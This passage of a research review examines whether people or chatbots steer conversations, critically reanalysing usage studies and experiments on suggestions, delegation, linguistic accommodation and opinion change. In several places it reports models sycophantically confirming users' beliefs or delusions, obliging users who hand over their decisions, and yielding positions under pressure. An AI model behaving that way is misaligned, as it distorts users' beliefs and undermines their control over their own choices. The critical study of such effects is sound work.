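| Starting point | 20% | 12% | 5 | 11% |
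| Attempts | 100% | 12% | 5 | 47% |
| Uptake | 20% | 65% | 5 | 50% |
| Length | 20% | 12% | 28 | 49% |

A rise in attempts is a change in the model, which its developer could reverse. A rise in uptake is more worrying in expert work, because it would mean that people had become more willing to let the model choose the next step.

Karnam and colleagues have good evidence that chatbots made suggestions more often after GPT-4o, because exchanges without one became less common. They also found that conversations with suggestions grew longer. They conclude that users became more likely to follow suggestions too, but they don't report the share followed before and after GPT-4o. Their labels would let them count followed and passed-over suggestions each month, which would show whether that share rose. Comparing conversations of equal length would account for the change in length.

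They found that, by early 2025, the share of participants with at least one "followed" conversation had caught up with the share who had at least one conversation in which they passed over every suggestion. This could happen even if uptake stayed constant, because a conversation counts as "followed" if the user follows just one suggestion and ignores the rest. With uptake fixed at 43%, a conversation with one suggestion has a 43% chance of counting as followed, and a conversation with three has an 81% chance. If a model makes more suggestions, more conversations will therefore count as followed, even if users respond exactly as before.

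Karnam and colleagues also suggest that successful steering keeps people talking longer. That may be true, but people have more chances to follow a suggestion in a longer conversation, so successful steering and conversation length would be correlated even if steering had no effect on length.

Growth in companion use, where people follow suggestions most, is far too small to explain the rise. It went from 5.7% of the average participant's exchanges in May 2024 to 9.1% by mid-2025. Even if all that growth had replaced adviser use, it would have raised the overall share of "followed" conversations by less than one percentage point. Topics changed more, with programming down 52% and role play up 186% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The people also changed, since those with histories from early 2023 were early adopters and others joined later. There was also no comparison group that kept the old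 model.

Another trend in the same histories supports the view that the product changed more than its users did. Karnam and colleagues counted how often each side wrote as if ChatGPT were a person, such as when ChatGPT called itself "I" or claimed to be glad, or when users said "please" or chatted casually. Such language rose from about 30% to about 60% of ChatGPT's messages after mid-2024, while it stayed between 20% and 30% of users' messages.

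### Questions that return the choice

Suppose the model had asked the hydrologist whether anything near the well had changed since March, and she had told it about the farm. GPT-4o would label this as successful steering, because she gave the model the information it requested. But the question would also have given her a chance to replace the model's framing with her own. Under the control rules from the telephone studies, a clarifying question doesn't take control away from the person who asked for help.

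The "followed" label therefore covers very different kinds of question. "Shall I draft the paragraph?" proposes a next step, while "What would you like to look at next?" lets the user choose one, yet any direct answer to the second question also counts as being steered. A model that ended every reply with that question would score close to the maximum for steering, even though the user made almost all the decisions. Separating concrete offers from clarifying and open questions would require only a new set of labels. Without that separation, nobody can tell how much of the rise reflects users losing the lead.

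The labels also miss steering that isn't phrased as a question. If the model had stopped after reporting that the sensor was drifting, the exchange would have been labeled neutral, even though that report directed the analysis more than any of the offers did. And if a person ignores a suggestion but returns to it two messages later, the suggestion is still labeled as passed over.

For these reasons the donated histories are evidence about the next step only.

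### Decisions that people hand over

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something closer to the loss of a decision. (This Sharma, then at Anthropic, is not the Sharma who studied interior designers.) They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In one example, a person who cares about a forest is short of time and asks a model to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If she submits a comment that doesn't express her position, her action doesn't fit her values, even though she sees the facts correctly and still cares about the forest.

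A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what she did after closing the chat. Sharma and colleagues therefore measure the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to it. They compare this with a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates the potential for harm, but actual harm depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

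They analysed 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its own account of the study:

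| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What severe means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The model confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the model |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user leaves many decisions and actions to it, across areas of life |

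Distorted actions are the rarest at the severe level and the most common at the other two. This is partly because the severe level is defined as involving several areas of life, and a conversation about one piece of work seldom does. Someone who repeatedly asks the model what to do, and leaves significant but isolated decisions to it, is rated moderate. Most experts who hand over their decisions would probably get this rating.

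The rates differ greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 3% on law and government, 1.2% on business and finance, and under 1% on software or on science and technology. The first filter removes purely technical tasks by design, and the ratings for actions concern choices that involve a person's values, so the low technical rates don't show that technical experts keep control of their judgments. For example, a conversation in which a hydrologist accepts a wrong diagnosis of her sensor might never reach the second model.

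The ratings are also less reliable than they appear. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

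The researchers also looked for signs that potential harm had become actual, such as a user regretting a message they had sent or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice often don't go back and tell it.

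Users mostly led these conversations, in the sense that they asked the questions. In one pattern, users had Claude write their romantic messages and tell them how many hours to wait before sending, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. After each reply, they came back to ask what to write next. Anthropic concludes that these users were not passively manipulated, and that they gave up their own judgment while Claude obliged instead of redirecting them.

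A user who keeps asking questions keeps taking control under the telephone rules, and exchanges in which the model only answers are neutral under Karnam and colleagues' labels. Neither method would show that the model was making the decisions. A study of who proposes the next step can therefore find nothing wrong in the conversations where people have handed over the most decisions.

Users often supplied the framing, too. When their beliefs were at risk, it was most often because Claude enthusiastically agreed with what they already believed, and Claude rarely invented things outright. These conversations tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation. When people left moral verdicts or actions to Claude, they usually did so to about the same degree throughout the conversation.

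Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to see whether disempowerment potential became more common as models advanced, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The sharp rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase continued for several months, which a change of model alone would not explain. Sensitive subjects also became more common, but the rates rose within those subjects too.

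The people who rate conversations are not a random sample, and better models may change which conversations they rate. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 rated conversations show the potential for disempowerment and another 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a new model halves the mistakes, only 800 ratings remain, and the share showing that potential rises from 4% to 5% even though nobody behaves differently. Users may also have grown more comfortable discussing their troubles. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations and don't claim to. Their data are consistent with people handing over more to newer models but are weak evidence for it.

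Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential harm was to users' beliefs, values or actions. Where there were signs of actual harm to values or actions, ratings fell below average, often because the user had expressed regret. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. User satisfaction is therefore a bad test of whether someone has kept control of how the conversation is framed.

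Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training by how much people would like them. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and selected the highest-scoring ones. This selection barely changed how common disempowering replies were. The result is less alarming than the thumbs-up data, but it means that ordinary training of this kind may do little to remove the problem.

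### Who adapts to whom

Usage records also show whose language changes during a conversation. *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (2011) calls accommodation symmetric when both speakers adapt to each other and asymmetric when only one does. Studies of chatbots use "asymmetric" more loosely, for cases where both adapt but one adapts much more than the other.

Blevins found that in WildChat, ChatGPT adapts to its users more than they adapt to it. This may be because ChatGPT answers questions while users ask them. Her comparison with human chats, in which volunteers helped people with the Ubuntu operating system, is evidence against this explanation, because helpers and askers took up each other's nouns almost equally (0.103 and 0.104). The comparison isn't conclusive, because longer messages have more room to repeat the other person's words, and by her word counts,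 messages average about 20 tokens in the Ubuntu chats and over 200 in English WildChat.

Users and chatbots may also adapt to each other at different times. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) examined 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o from WildChat. To isolate adaptation to a particular partner, they compared each message with the partner's previous message and with a random message from another conversation. GPT-4o adapted strongly at the start and then levelled off. Users converged slowly over later turns in how often they used pronouns such as "I" and "you", but not in their use of word types more closely tied to topic.

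The gradual change is so small that its statistical significance depends on details of the analysis (p = 0.056 in one version and p = 0.003 in another), although it held up across a range of random comparison messages. Blevins found no consistent trend over turns but points out that both results can be true, since people who adapt by the same amount at every turn may still grow more alike overall. In either case, adopting a model's pronouns is very different from letting it direct the work.

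*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, the largest of these studies, covers 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. The two sides converged in meaning in about 77% of the conversations and diverged in wording in about 57%. The abstract calls accommodation "asymmetric and AI-led" but does not define "AI-led". The term could mean that the AI does most of the adapting, as in WildChat, in which case the AI is following its users rather than leading them. It could also mean that users move towards the AI, which would conflict with Blevins's result. The first reading seems more likely, but the term is too ambiguous to cite as evidence that chatbots lead.

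Mitiaeva and Xiao compared GPT generations in WildChat and found that ChatGPT used more moral language than its users did. Moral language is one way to frame a question, and GPT-3.5 used the most while GPT-4.1 Mini used the least, so newer models don't have more influence of every kind. Karnam and colleagues found the opposite trend for suggestions, which increased with newer models. In both comparisons, though, different people used the different models.

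Mitiaeva and Xiao also found that people's messages resembled the model's more closely after it used phrases that ask for or hand over control, such as "Should I call someone for you?" They interpret this as cooperation. The resemblance could equally come from people accepting the model's offers, because a person who accepts an offer often repeats its words.

Records of models released in 2026 are harder to find. The donated histories run into January 2026, but Karnam and colleagues stopped their analysis at October 2025 because too few participants were active in the later months. The Claude sample dates from December 2025. There is at least one newer collection, of 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, but it concerns work.

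## Records of chatbot use for work

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, report that the person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. The Stanford team used a random sample of 249,834 consumer conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. In the paper, "led" means something narrower than deciding the topic, the next step and the framing, so the figure is not strong evidence that models direct very little of what people do with them.

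The Stanford sample also contains much that isn't work, including many questions about health and lifestyle, and none of its labels identifies experts. In a report on usage in February, Anthropic (2026) classed 42% of Claude.ai conversations as personal.

### How Clio labels conversations

Shao and colleagues wrote questions about the conversations, and Anthropic ran the questions through Clio, its tool for studying how people use Claude without revealing what any individual wrote. A language model reads each conversation and answers the questions, such as how the user treated Claude's output. Clio then groups conversations with the same or similar answers into clusters. The researchers received only the clusters, each with its size, a short description and a breakdown of its conversations by their answers to the other questions. They could count how often people criticised Claude's output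 in high-stakes tasks, but they couldn't read a conversation to check an answer or see what happened before the criticism.

They had tested the questions beforehand on public conversations from WildChat. For each question, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which at first matched only 56% of the time. They then reworded the questions until all the model's labels matched theirs. This is a weak test because a classifier that is right 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting ten out of ten, and a much better chance if someone keeps rewording the question until it does. They also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to check whether the labels spread across the categories, but did not check whether those labels were correct.

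### The Human Agency Scale

The team measured task agency, meaning how much control and responsibility a person keeps, using the five-level Human Agency Scale from an earlier Stanford study of the US workforce.

| Level | Definition given to the classifier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task alone | From a one-sentence request, the model decides a story's plot, pacing and prose |
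| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input to do its best | A user asks how the director Ari Aster would remake an old horror film, then asks for three scenes |
| H3 | The two are equal partners and do better together than either alone | The model suggests which synthesizer is on a recording, and the user thinks it sounds like a different one |
| H4, "human leads, AI assists" | The AI requires human input to complete the task | A user sets elaborate rules for how the model must answer, then asks for a guide to knowing their authentic self |
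| H5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | The hydrologist dictates every sentence and the model corrects the spelling |

The first four examples come from the WildChat conversations that Shao and colleagues reproduce. They found no clean example of H5, so the last one is invented.

The definition of H4 concerns what the AI needs, not who is in charge. A doctor needs a patient's input to make a diagnosis, but that doesn't mean the patient leads the consultation. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test that uses the same scale to set in advance how much authority a person has over an AI system, describes H4 as a human-led process that takes substantial human input. That is much closer to what most readers will understand by "human leads". The classifier was also given the label's name, so it may sometimes have relied on the name instead of the definition. Even in the published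 example of H4, the model chose every step of the guide, although the user dictated the form of the answers at length.

The hydrologist's conversation would probably count as H4 too. Without her message about the farm, the model would have finished a report that blamed a faulty sensor, so it needed her input to get the task right. Until that message, though, the model had supplied the framing and most of the next steps.

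Clio assigned a level to 244,959 conversations. Of these, 72% were at H4, 18.2% were at H1 or H2, and the remaining 10% or so were at H3 or H5. The share at H1 or H2 varied widely by task. It was 58.7% for making presentation decks, 53.3% for converting documents between formats and 42.9% for creating spreadsheets, but 4.9% for personal medical guidance and 4.2% for troubleshooting consumer hardware.

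This order makes sense as a ranking of how much people have to tell the model. Converting a document takes one instruction, while getting medical guidance means describing symptoms, and fixing a printer means reporting which light is flashing. But it is an odd ranking of who directs the conversation, because people ask for medical guidance when they don't know what to do next. The instructors in the water-pump dialogues also depended on what their apprentices told them, yet they kept control almost throughout.

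For nearly every kind of task, conversations spanned the whole range of levels. Shao and colleagues conclude that people decide in each conversation how much control to keep. Some people surely do, but the same spread would appear if, for example, some presentations required more information than others.

### Vague requests

People mostly gave Claude loose instructions. On a scale of precision from 1 to 6, the most common score was 2, a general direction without precision, and the mean was 2.74. On a second scale, for how far users divided the work into steps, 41% of conversations were at the lowest level, where the user asks for the entire final output in one go. (The main text of the paper describes five-point scales, but the instructions to the classifier have six.)

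Shao and colleagues take this to mean that people think of using Claude as autonomous delegation, not step-by-step management. That is hard to reconcile with a finding that people lead in 72% of conversations, and both results must include some of the same conversations. Only about 29% of all conversations fell outside H4, so even if all of those were all-at-once requests, at least 11% of conversations were both all-at-once requests and "human-led". The true overlap is probably larger. Clio's output links each label to the others, so the researchers could report the exact figure.

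"Human leads" may only partly describe such a request. If the hydrologist types "write up why well 4 dropped in March", she has chosen the topic, and she can refuse the result. By the rules from the telephone studies, she also has control because she gave a command. Most Claude users would have control by the same rules, at least at the start, since the classifier labeled the tone of 81.5% of conversations as terse commands or bare requests. But her command leaves the model to decide whether the problem is with the sensor or the water, and which steps to take in which order.

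A user may lead later, by changing what the model produces. Users most often reworked Claude's output significantly over further exchanges. This is a real way of directing work, and many managers rely mainly on it. Its weakness is that every revision starts from the model's draft and whatever framing it contains.

### Behaviour as stakes rise

Shao and colleagues also rated the stakes of the work by how reversible it was, how many people would see it and how much damage an error could do. About a third of conversations had no task with clear stakes. Of the rest, 20% involved ephemeral work, such as private notes, and 24% involved operational work, such as documents for a team. Consequential work, such as a quarterly report to management, made up 44%, and high-stakes work, such as a regulatory filing, made up 12%.

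Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones. As the stakes rose, requests became about a fifth more precise, and the share of conversations in which people used the output verbatim fell steadily from 21% to 13%. Even 13% may be too high, because people can edit a draft after copying it out of the chat.

The pattern changes for high-stakes tasks. Significant reworking rose from 46% of ephemeral tasks to 60% of consequential ones, then fell to 52% of high-stakes ones. Critique also fell between consequential and high-stakes tasks, while conversations in which people mainly asked Claude to explain its output rose from 11% to 21%. People also did not divide high-stakes requests into more steps than consequential ones.

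In their conclusion, Shao and colleagues warn that this may weaken human oversight where it matters most. In their results section, however, they interpret the same figures as people examining the output most closely before relying on it.

The labels give the rival reading some support. Each conversation got a single label for how the user mainly treated the output, so a user who asked six questions and then corrected one serious error could easily count as seeking to understand. The mix of tasks also changes with the stakes. High-stakes work was most common in legal and financial guidance, where it made up about 24% of conversations, and someone asking what a contract clause means has nothing to rewrite.

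The worry remains, because asking a model to explain itself is a poor test of its framing. If the hydrologist asks why the model suspects the sensor, she will get a fuller account of sensor drift. To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know whether people who asked for explanations went on to catch mistakes, but Clio's clusters don't show the order of events within a conversation.

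### After something goes wrong

Almost half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress towards a goal. Claude's mistakes and limits alone caused the friction in 38.6% of these conversations. In another 42%, Claude misread an underspecified request, and in 18.8% underspecification alone was the cause. Underspecified requests therefore played a part in about three-fifths of the conversations with friction, so asking for everything at once often makes more work for people later.

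People responded actively in 78.7% of conversations with friction, but not all of these responses took back the lead. Active responses include pressing Claude to get past a refusal and pasting in a document that Claude couldn't open, though the latter is closer to doing what the model needs. Passive responses include leaving Claude to sort the problem out and changing the subject.

Challenging the model's reasoning was the most successful response, ending productively in 81.5% of cases. Asking for a simpler output ended productively in 80.3%, and correcting a factual error in 76.8%. Rewording a request without changing its substance worked less well, ending unproductively in 19.8% of cases, and in 40.4% when the user had removed an image and tried again.

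These figures don't establish that people should argue with the model more and rephrase less, though that may be good advice, because people choose their response to suit the problem. Someone who challenges Claude's reasoning usually has a reason to think it is wrong, and so probably knows the subject, while a person whose image won't load has a problem that no wording can fix. Their results might hardly change if they swapped tactics.

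The classifier also judges from the transcript whether friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, better understanding or improved output. Nobody checked the answers, so a conversation can look productive when the model gracefully backs down from a correct answer. A conversation counts as having friction only if it visibly goes wrong. If the hydrologist had accepted the paragraph about the sensor, Clio might well have recorded a smooth conversation.

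### Delegation since January 2025

Two weeks of data can't show whether people lead less than they used to. The best available trend for Claude comes from the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its models. Each report sorts conversations into five types. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Anthropic counts this as automation, and counts conversations in which people learn something, check their work or improve it over several rounds as augmentation, or collaboration.

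| Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Collaboration | 56% | 47% | 52% |

(The August figures for automation and collaboration follow from the changes that Anthropic reports for November.)

When the directive share jumped in August, Anthropic's *Economic Index* concluded that users were entrusting Claude with more autonomy. By November, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Anthropic (2026) still saw an underlying trend towards automation, but accepted that the August data had overstated its speed. The trend amounts to four percentage points over ten months, based on samples that each cover one week. In February 2026 collaboration rose slightly again, to 53%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

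People moving to other products could explain part of the reversal. Suppose 39 of 100 Claude.ai conversations are directive, and ten of those move to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for agentic work, in which the model carries out many steps by itself. Of the 90 that remain, 29 are directive. The directive share on Claude.ai has then fallen to 32%, the same as in November, even though people delegate as much as before. Coding did shrink as a share of Claude.ai use, from 40% in March 2025 to 34% in November. But Anthropic found the return to collaboration across most kinds of work, and suggests that new features for creating files and remembering earlier chats encouraged it.

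Even Anthropic's own measures gave mixed results in February. Collaboration rose slightly, but users also gave Claude more autonomy, which a classifier rates separately. Both can happen at once if people go through more rounds but leave more to the model in each. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier delegated less and worked over more rounds than newer users. Experience may teach people to keep more control over their work, although early adopters may also have been different from the start.

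### Planning and execution in agentic tools

The Stanford sample leaves out the agentic products Claude Code and Cowork, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to them. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. Writing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

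The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from people delegating more of the same tasks. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions with Sonnet, its mid-range model. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This complicates any claim that control of the conversation shifts as models advance, because a person can delegate far more work by switching to a different program that uses the same model.

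Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring who directs the work than the Human Agency Scale does. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

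So people can make most of the decisions about a task while leaving most of the steps to the AI. This is somewhat reassuring, but the classifier gives trivial and crucial decisions the same weight. It may also miss a decision that nobody discussed. If the hydrologist asked Claude Code to clean up her readings, and the program it wrote treated every sudden fall as a sensor error, the classifier could count that choice as execution even though it determines what her report concludes.

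On average, a prompt from a user whom the classifier rated an expert at the task led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' ended in success that could be verified from the transcript, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of the novices'. This suggests that people who know their subject can safely hand over more of the execution. However, one signal of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so users were rated experts partly because they were already leading the conversation.

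### More suggestions and human-led work

Karnam and colleagues found that ChatGPT made suggestions more often after GPT-4o was introduced. This is compatible with the Stanford result, which covers only one fortnight and so can't contradict a rise over several years. Even in the ChatGPT histories, people followed a suggestion in fewer than one in five exchanges. The products and users also differ, and Claude may not make suggestions as often as ChatGPT does.

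The two studies can score the same turn in opposite ways. If the hydrologist mentions the farm because the model asked what had changed near the well, she is following the model under the labels for the ChatGPT histories. On the Human Agency Scale, she is leading, because the AI needed her input to complete the task. So if models ask more clarifying questions, both figures can rise.

Offers to do more work have a less predictable effect on the classifier's rating. A user who answers "yes please" five times follows five suggestions, and the classifier might reasonably rate the conversation H2, since she contributed almost nothing. But if she had opened with a long description of her wells, it might assign H4 even with the same five replies. Anthropic could measure how often this happens by using Clio to label followed suggestions and agency levels in the same conversations.

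## Experiments with human participants

In usage records, people choose their own tool, task and way of working, so it is hard to tell what caused any difference between them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different ways of working.

### Ideas that people develop and ideas that models rewrite

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 British adults to invent a new use for part of a car, such as its cameras or speakers. They randomly assigned each person to one of five ways of working, four of which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

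| Way of working | What the model did | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question mode | Used facts and analogies to prompt three alternative ideas, then asked about the one the person chose | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestion mode | Offered three alternative ideas, then three ways to develop one | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Model-led | Rewrote an idea of up to ten words | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
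| Ordinary chat | Replied to whatever the person typed | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No model | Nothing | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Four people from the innovation department of a large car maker rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. An idea's quality is the average of their ratings, and its diversity is its cosine distance from the average of the group's other ideas. Participants rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 7 and their mental effort from 0 to 100.

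Compared with working without a model, rewriting raised quality by 0.55 standard deviations and question mode raised it by 0.36. Suggestion mode (0.13) and ordinary chat (0.02) made no significant difference. According to the abstract, the human-led mode produced better ideas, but only one of the two human-led modes did so.

Rewriting also made ideas more alike and left people feeling that the ideas were less their own. Question mode scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than rewriting on diversity and 0.57 higher on ownership. Similar ideas are a problem for a company that collects a hundred in order to develop one, because near-duplicates give it fewer real options, though they do no harm to a single inventor. Maier and colleagues coded 20 of the model-led conversations by hand and found that 90% of the people had simply accepted the rewrite.

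Question mode may reduce quality only slightly. Its average quality was about 0.2 standard deviations below that of rewriting, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The clearer drawback is effort, which people rated at 60 out of 100 in question mode and 41 with rewriting.

In the second study, 640 people each proposed a product that British students would buy for under £40, and students rated the results. In the first study, only the model-led group had a ten-word limit, which could by itself have reduced their sense of ownership, so this time everyone could write up to 15 words at the start. Rewriting and question mode now raised quality almost equally (0.50 and 0.49). Question mode again produced more diverse ideas than rewriting (0.39) and a stronger sense of ownership (0.49). Suggestion mode again did not improve quality, but its ideas were now far more diverse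 than the rewritten ones (1.04), so the effect of suggestions on diversity seems to depend on the task.

Maier and colleagues write that the gains in quality from rewriting and question mode carried over to the students' willingness to buy. Their averages support this for question mode (2.51, against 2.34 with no model) but not for a single rewrite (2.24).

In these studies, "human-led" means that the person develops the idea. In question mode, the software moved people from one phase to the next and the model asked the questions, so the model often had the lead under the control rules from the telephone studies. In ordinary chat, people chose the next step, but their ideas were no better than those produced alone, and in the first study they felt the least ownership of their ideas. One likely reason is that they could paste in whatever GPT-4.1 wrote. A model can therefore choose the next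 step in a way that makes a person contribute more.

The second study also included a model-led version in which the model offered several options at each of two stages and the person picked among them. Feelings of ownership were 1.33 standard deviations higher in question mode than in this version, compared with 0.49 higher than in the single-rewrite version. The planned tests don't compare the two model-led versions directly, but the figures suggest that people felt less like authors when they repeatedly chose from a model's options than when they accepted one finished rewrite. The hydrologist who approves a script, then more scripts, then a paragraph is in a similar position. Ownership is only a feeling, though, and she could feel that a conclusion was entirely hers after taking its framing from the model.

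### A coding assistant that proposes the next prompt

*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (Wittig, Mailach and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that made suggestions throughout a four-month project. Computer science students at two German universities built a web application in teams, and the researchers randomly assigned each team to one of three chatbots. The study was published in August 2026, but the students did the work with GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24.

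The control group used unmodified GPT-4. For the context group, the software added a description of the project and the student's stated purpose to the model's instructions. The proactive assistant followed its answers with questions the student might want to ask next. A hidden second model also reviewed the student's prompts, suggested better versions and gave advice. Wittig and colleagues excluded students who wrote very few or extremely many prompts, which left 64.

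| | Control | Context | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per conversation | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Prompt tokens per conversation | 4,638 | 7,191 | 5,995 |
| Conversations started to generate code | 30% | 52% | 44% |
| Conversations started to ask about a language or framework | 31% | 2% | 12% |

The number of prompts did not differ significantly between groups. Wittig and colleagues say the proactive group needed fewer, but its average was slightly above the control group's, and the claim seems to be based on short conversations early in the project. The amount of prompt text did differ. A randomly chosen proactive conversation would have more of it than a randomly chosen control conversation about 58% of the time. The assistant may have written some of the extra text, since students could continue with its improved version of their prompt.

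The shift in stated intentions is weak evidence that the proactive assistant led students from learning about code to having it written. Students chose a purpose from a list before each conversation began, so suggestions during the conversation could not have affected that choice. Earlier conversations might have, but the context group chose code generation even more often without receiving any follow-up suggestions. The statistical test also treats about 900 conversations as independent, although they came from 64 students in about two dozen teams, so the habits of a few busy teams could produce much of the difference.

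Students were also poor at stating what they wanted. Wittig and colleagues read 135 conversations and found that only 39% kept to the stated purpose throughout, while about a quarter departed from it in the first prompt. In the proactive group, 47% of conversations kept to their purpose, compared with 38% in the control group, but the difference was not significant. Follow-up questions drawn from the last answer could well keep a conversation on its subject, which helps a student who tends to wander but would also have kept the hydrologist on sensor drift.

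About two-thirds of students in the proactive group used a suggested question or an improved prompt at least once, but this figure does not show how often they did so. Use declined over the months. Wittig and colleagues suggest that students had learned to manage without help, but the students may also have grown tired of the feature. In the donated ChatGPT histories, by contrast, following suggestions became more common over the years.

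The proactive group gave its assistant the highest helpfulness rating, 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in the control group. The researchers also found no sign that their interventions did harm. This is weak evidence that the interventions were harmless, because survey replies fell from 47 in the first month to 13 in the last, and the code analysis tracked how much generated code students kept and changed, which is a poor measure of the code's quality.

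### Changes of opinion on both sides

Other experiments have asked whether the person or the model changes position when they disagree. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. A second debated with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the opposite side. A third did the same with a version that also had information about their background and opinions. The debates lasted at least ten minutes.

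| Average change on a five-point scale | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

(The paper gives its final sample as 259, but the three groups add up to 249.)

Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted while the model's outputs changed substantially. The claim about people is too strong, because those who debated the ordinary chatbot moved by 0.87 points, almost three-quarters as far as the model. Debating moved people only slightly more than reading did, and the difference was not statistically significant. The averages also ignore direction, so they count people as having moved if they became more opposed to the model's view or simply answered the same question a little differently the second time.

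The model's average needs even more caution. The researchers instructed the model to start on the opposite side of the scale from the person, so it had much more room to move towards the person than away. They measured its final position by giving GPT-4o the conversation and asking it to rate its own agreement. Without a comparison conversation in which the person made no arguments, nobody can tell how much milder the rating would have become anyway. The transcripts do support the conclusion that GPT-4o gave way easily. According to a classifier built on GPT-4.1, when people made a logical argument, the model's next reply shifted position 41% of the time.

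People may adapt less to an AI partner's choices than to a human's. In *Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025), 20 British participants played a game in which two players type a word at the same time, see each other's choice, and try to arrive at the same word without reusing any. The partner was sometimes a human and sometimes GPT-4o, and the on-screen label identifying the partner was sometimes false. Pairs succeeded about equally often, but they took 8.4 rounds with GPT-4o and 6.4 with a human. People also chose words less closely related to the partner's last word when the partner was GPT-4o, regardless of the label.

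Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed GPT-4o adapting to their words and so adapted less themselves. That would be the opposite of the usual worry, that people follow machines. However, the scores came from a database of word associations, so people's scores would also fall if GPT-4o chose words with fewer listed associations. The sample is very small too. Still, the design has an advantage over larger experiments because it separates the effect of how a partner behaves from the effect of believing it is an AI.

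In the voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, people changed their opinions after talking with a model. The researchers asked 616 British adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views without hearing a reply. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model had instructions to hold that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it had the opposite instructions. With no assigned position, the model still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", so a developer can shift opinions without asking a model to take a side.

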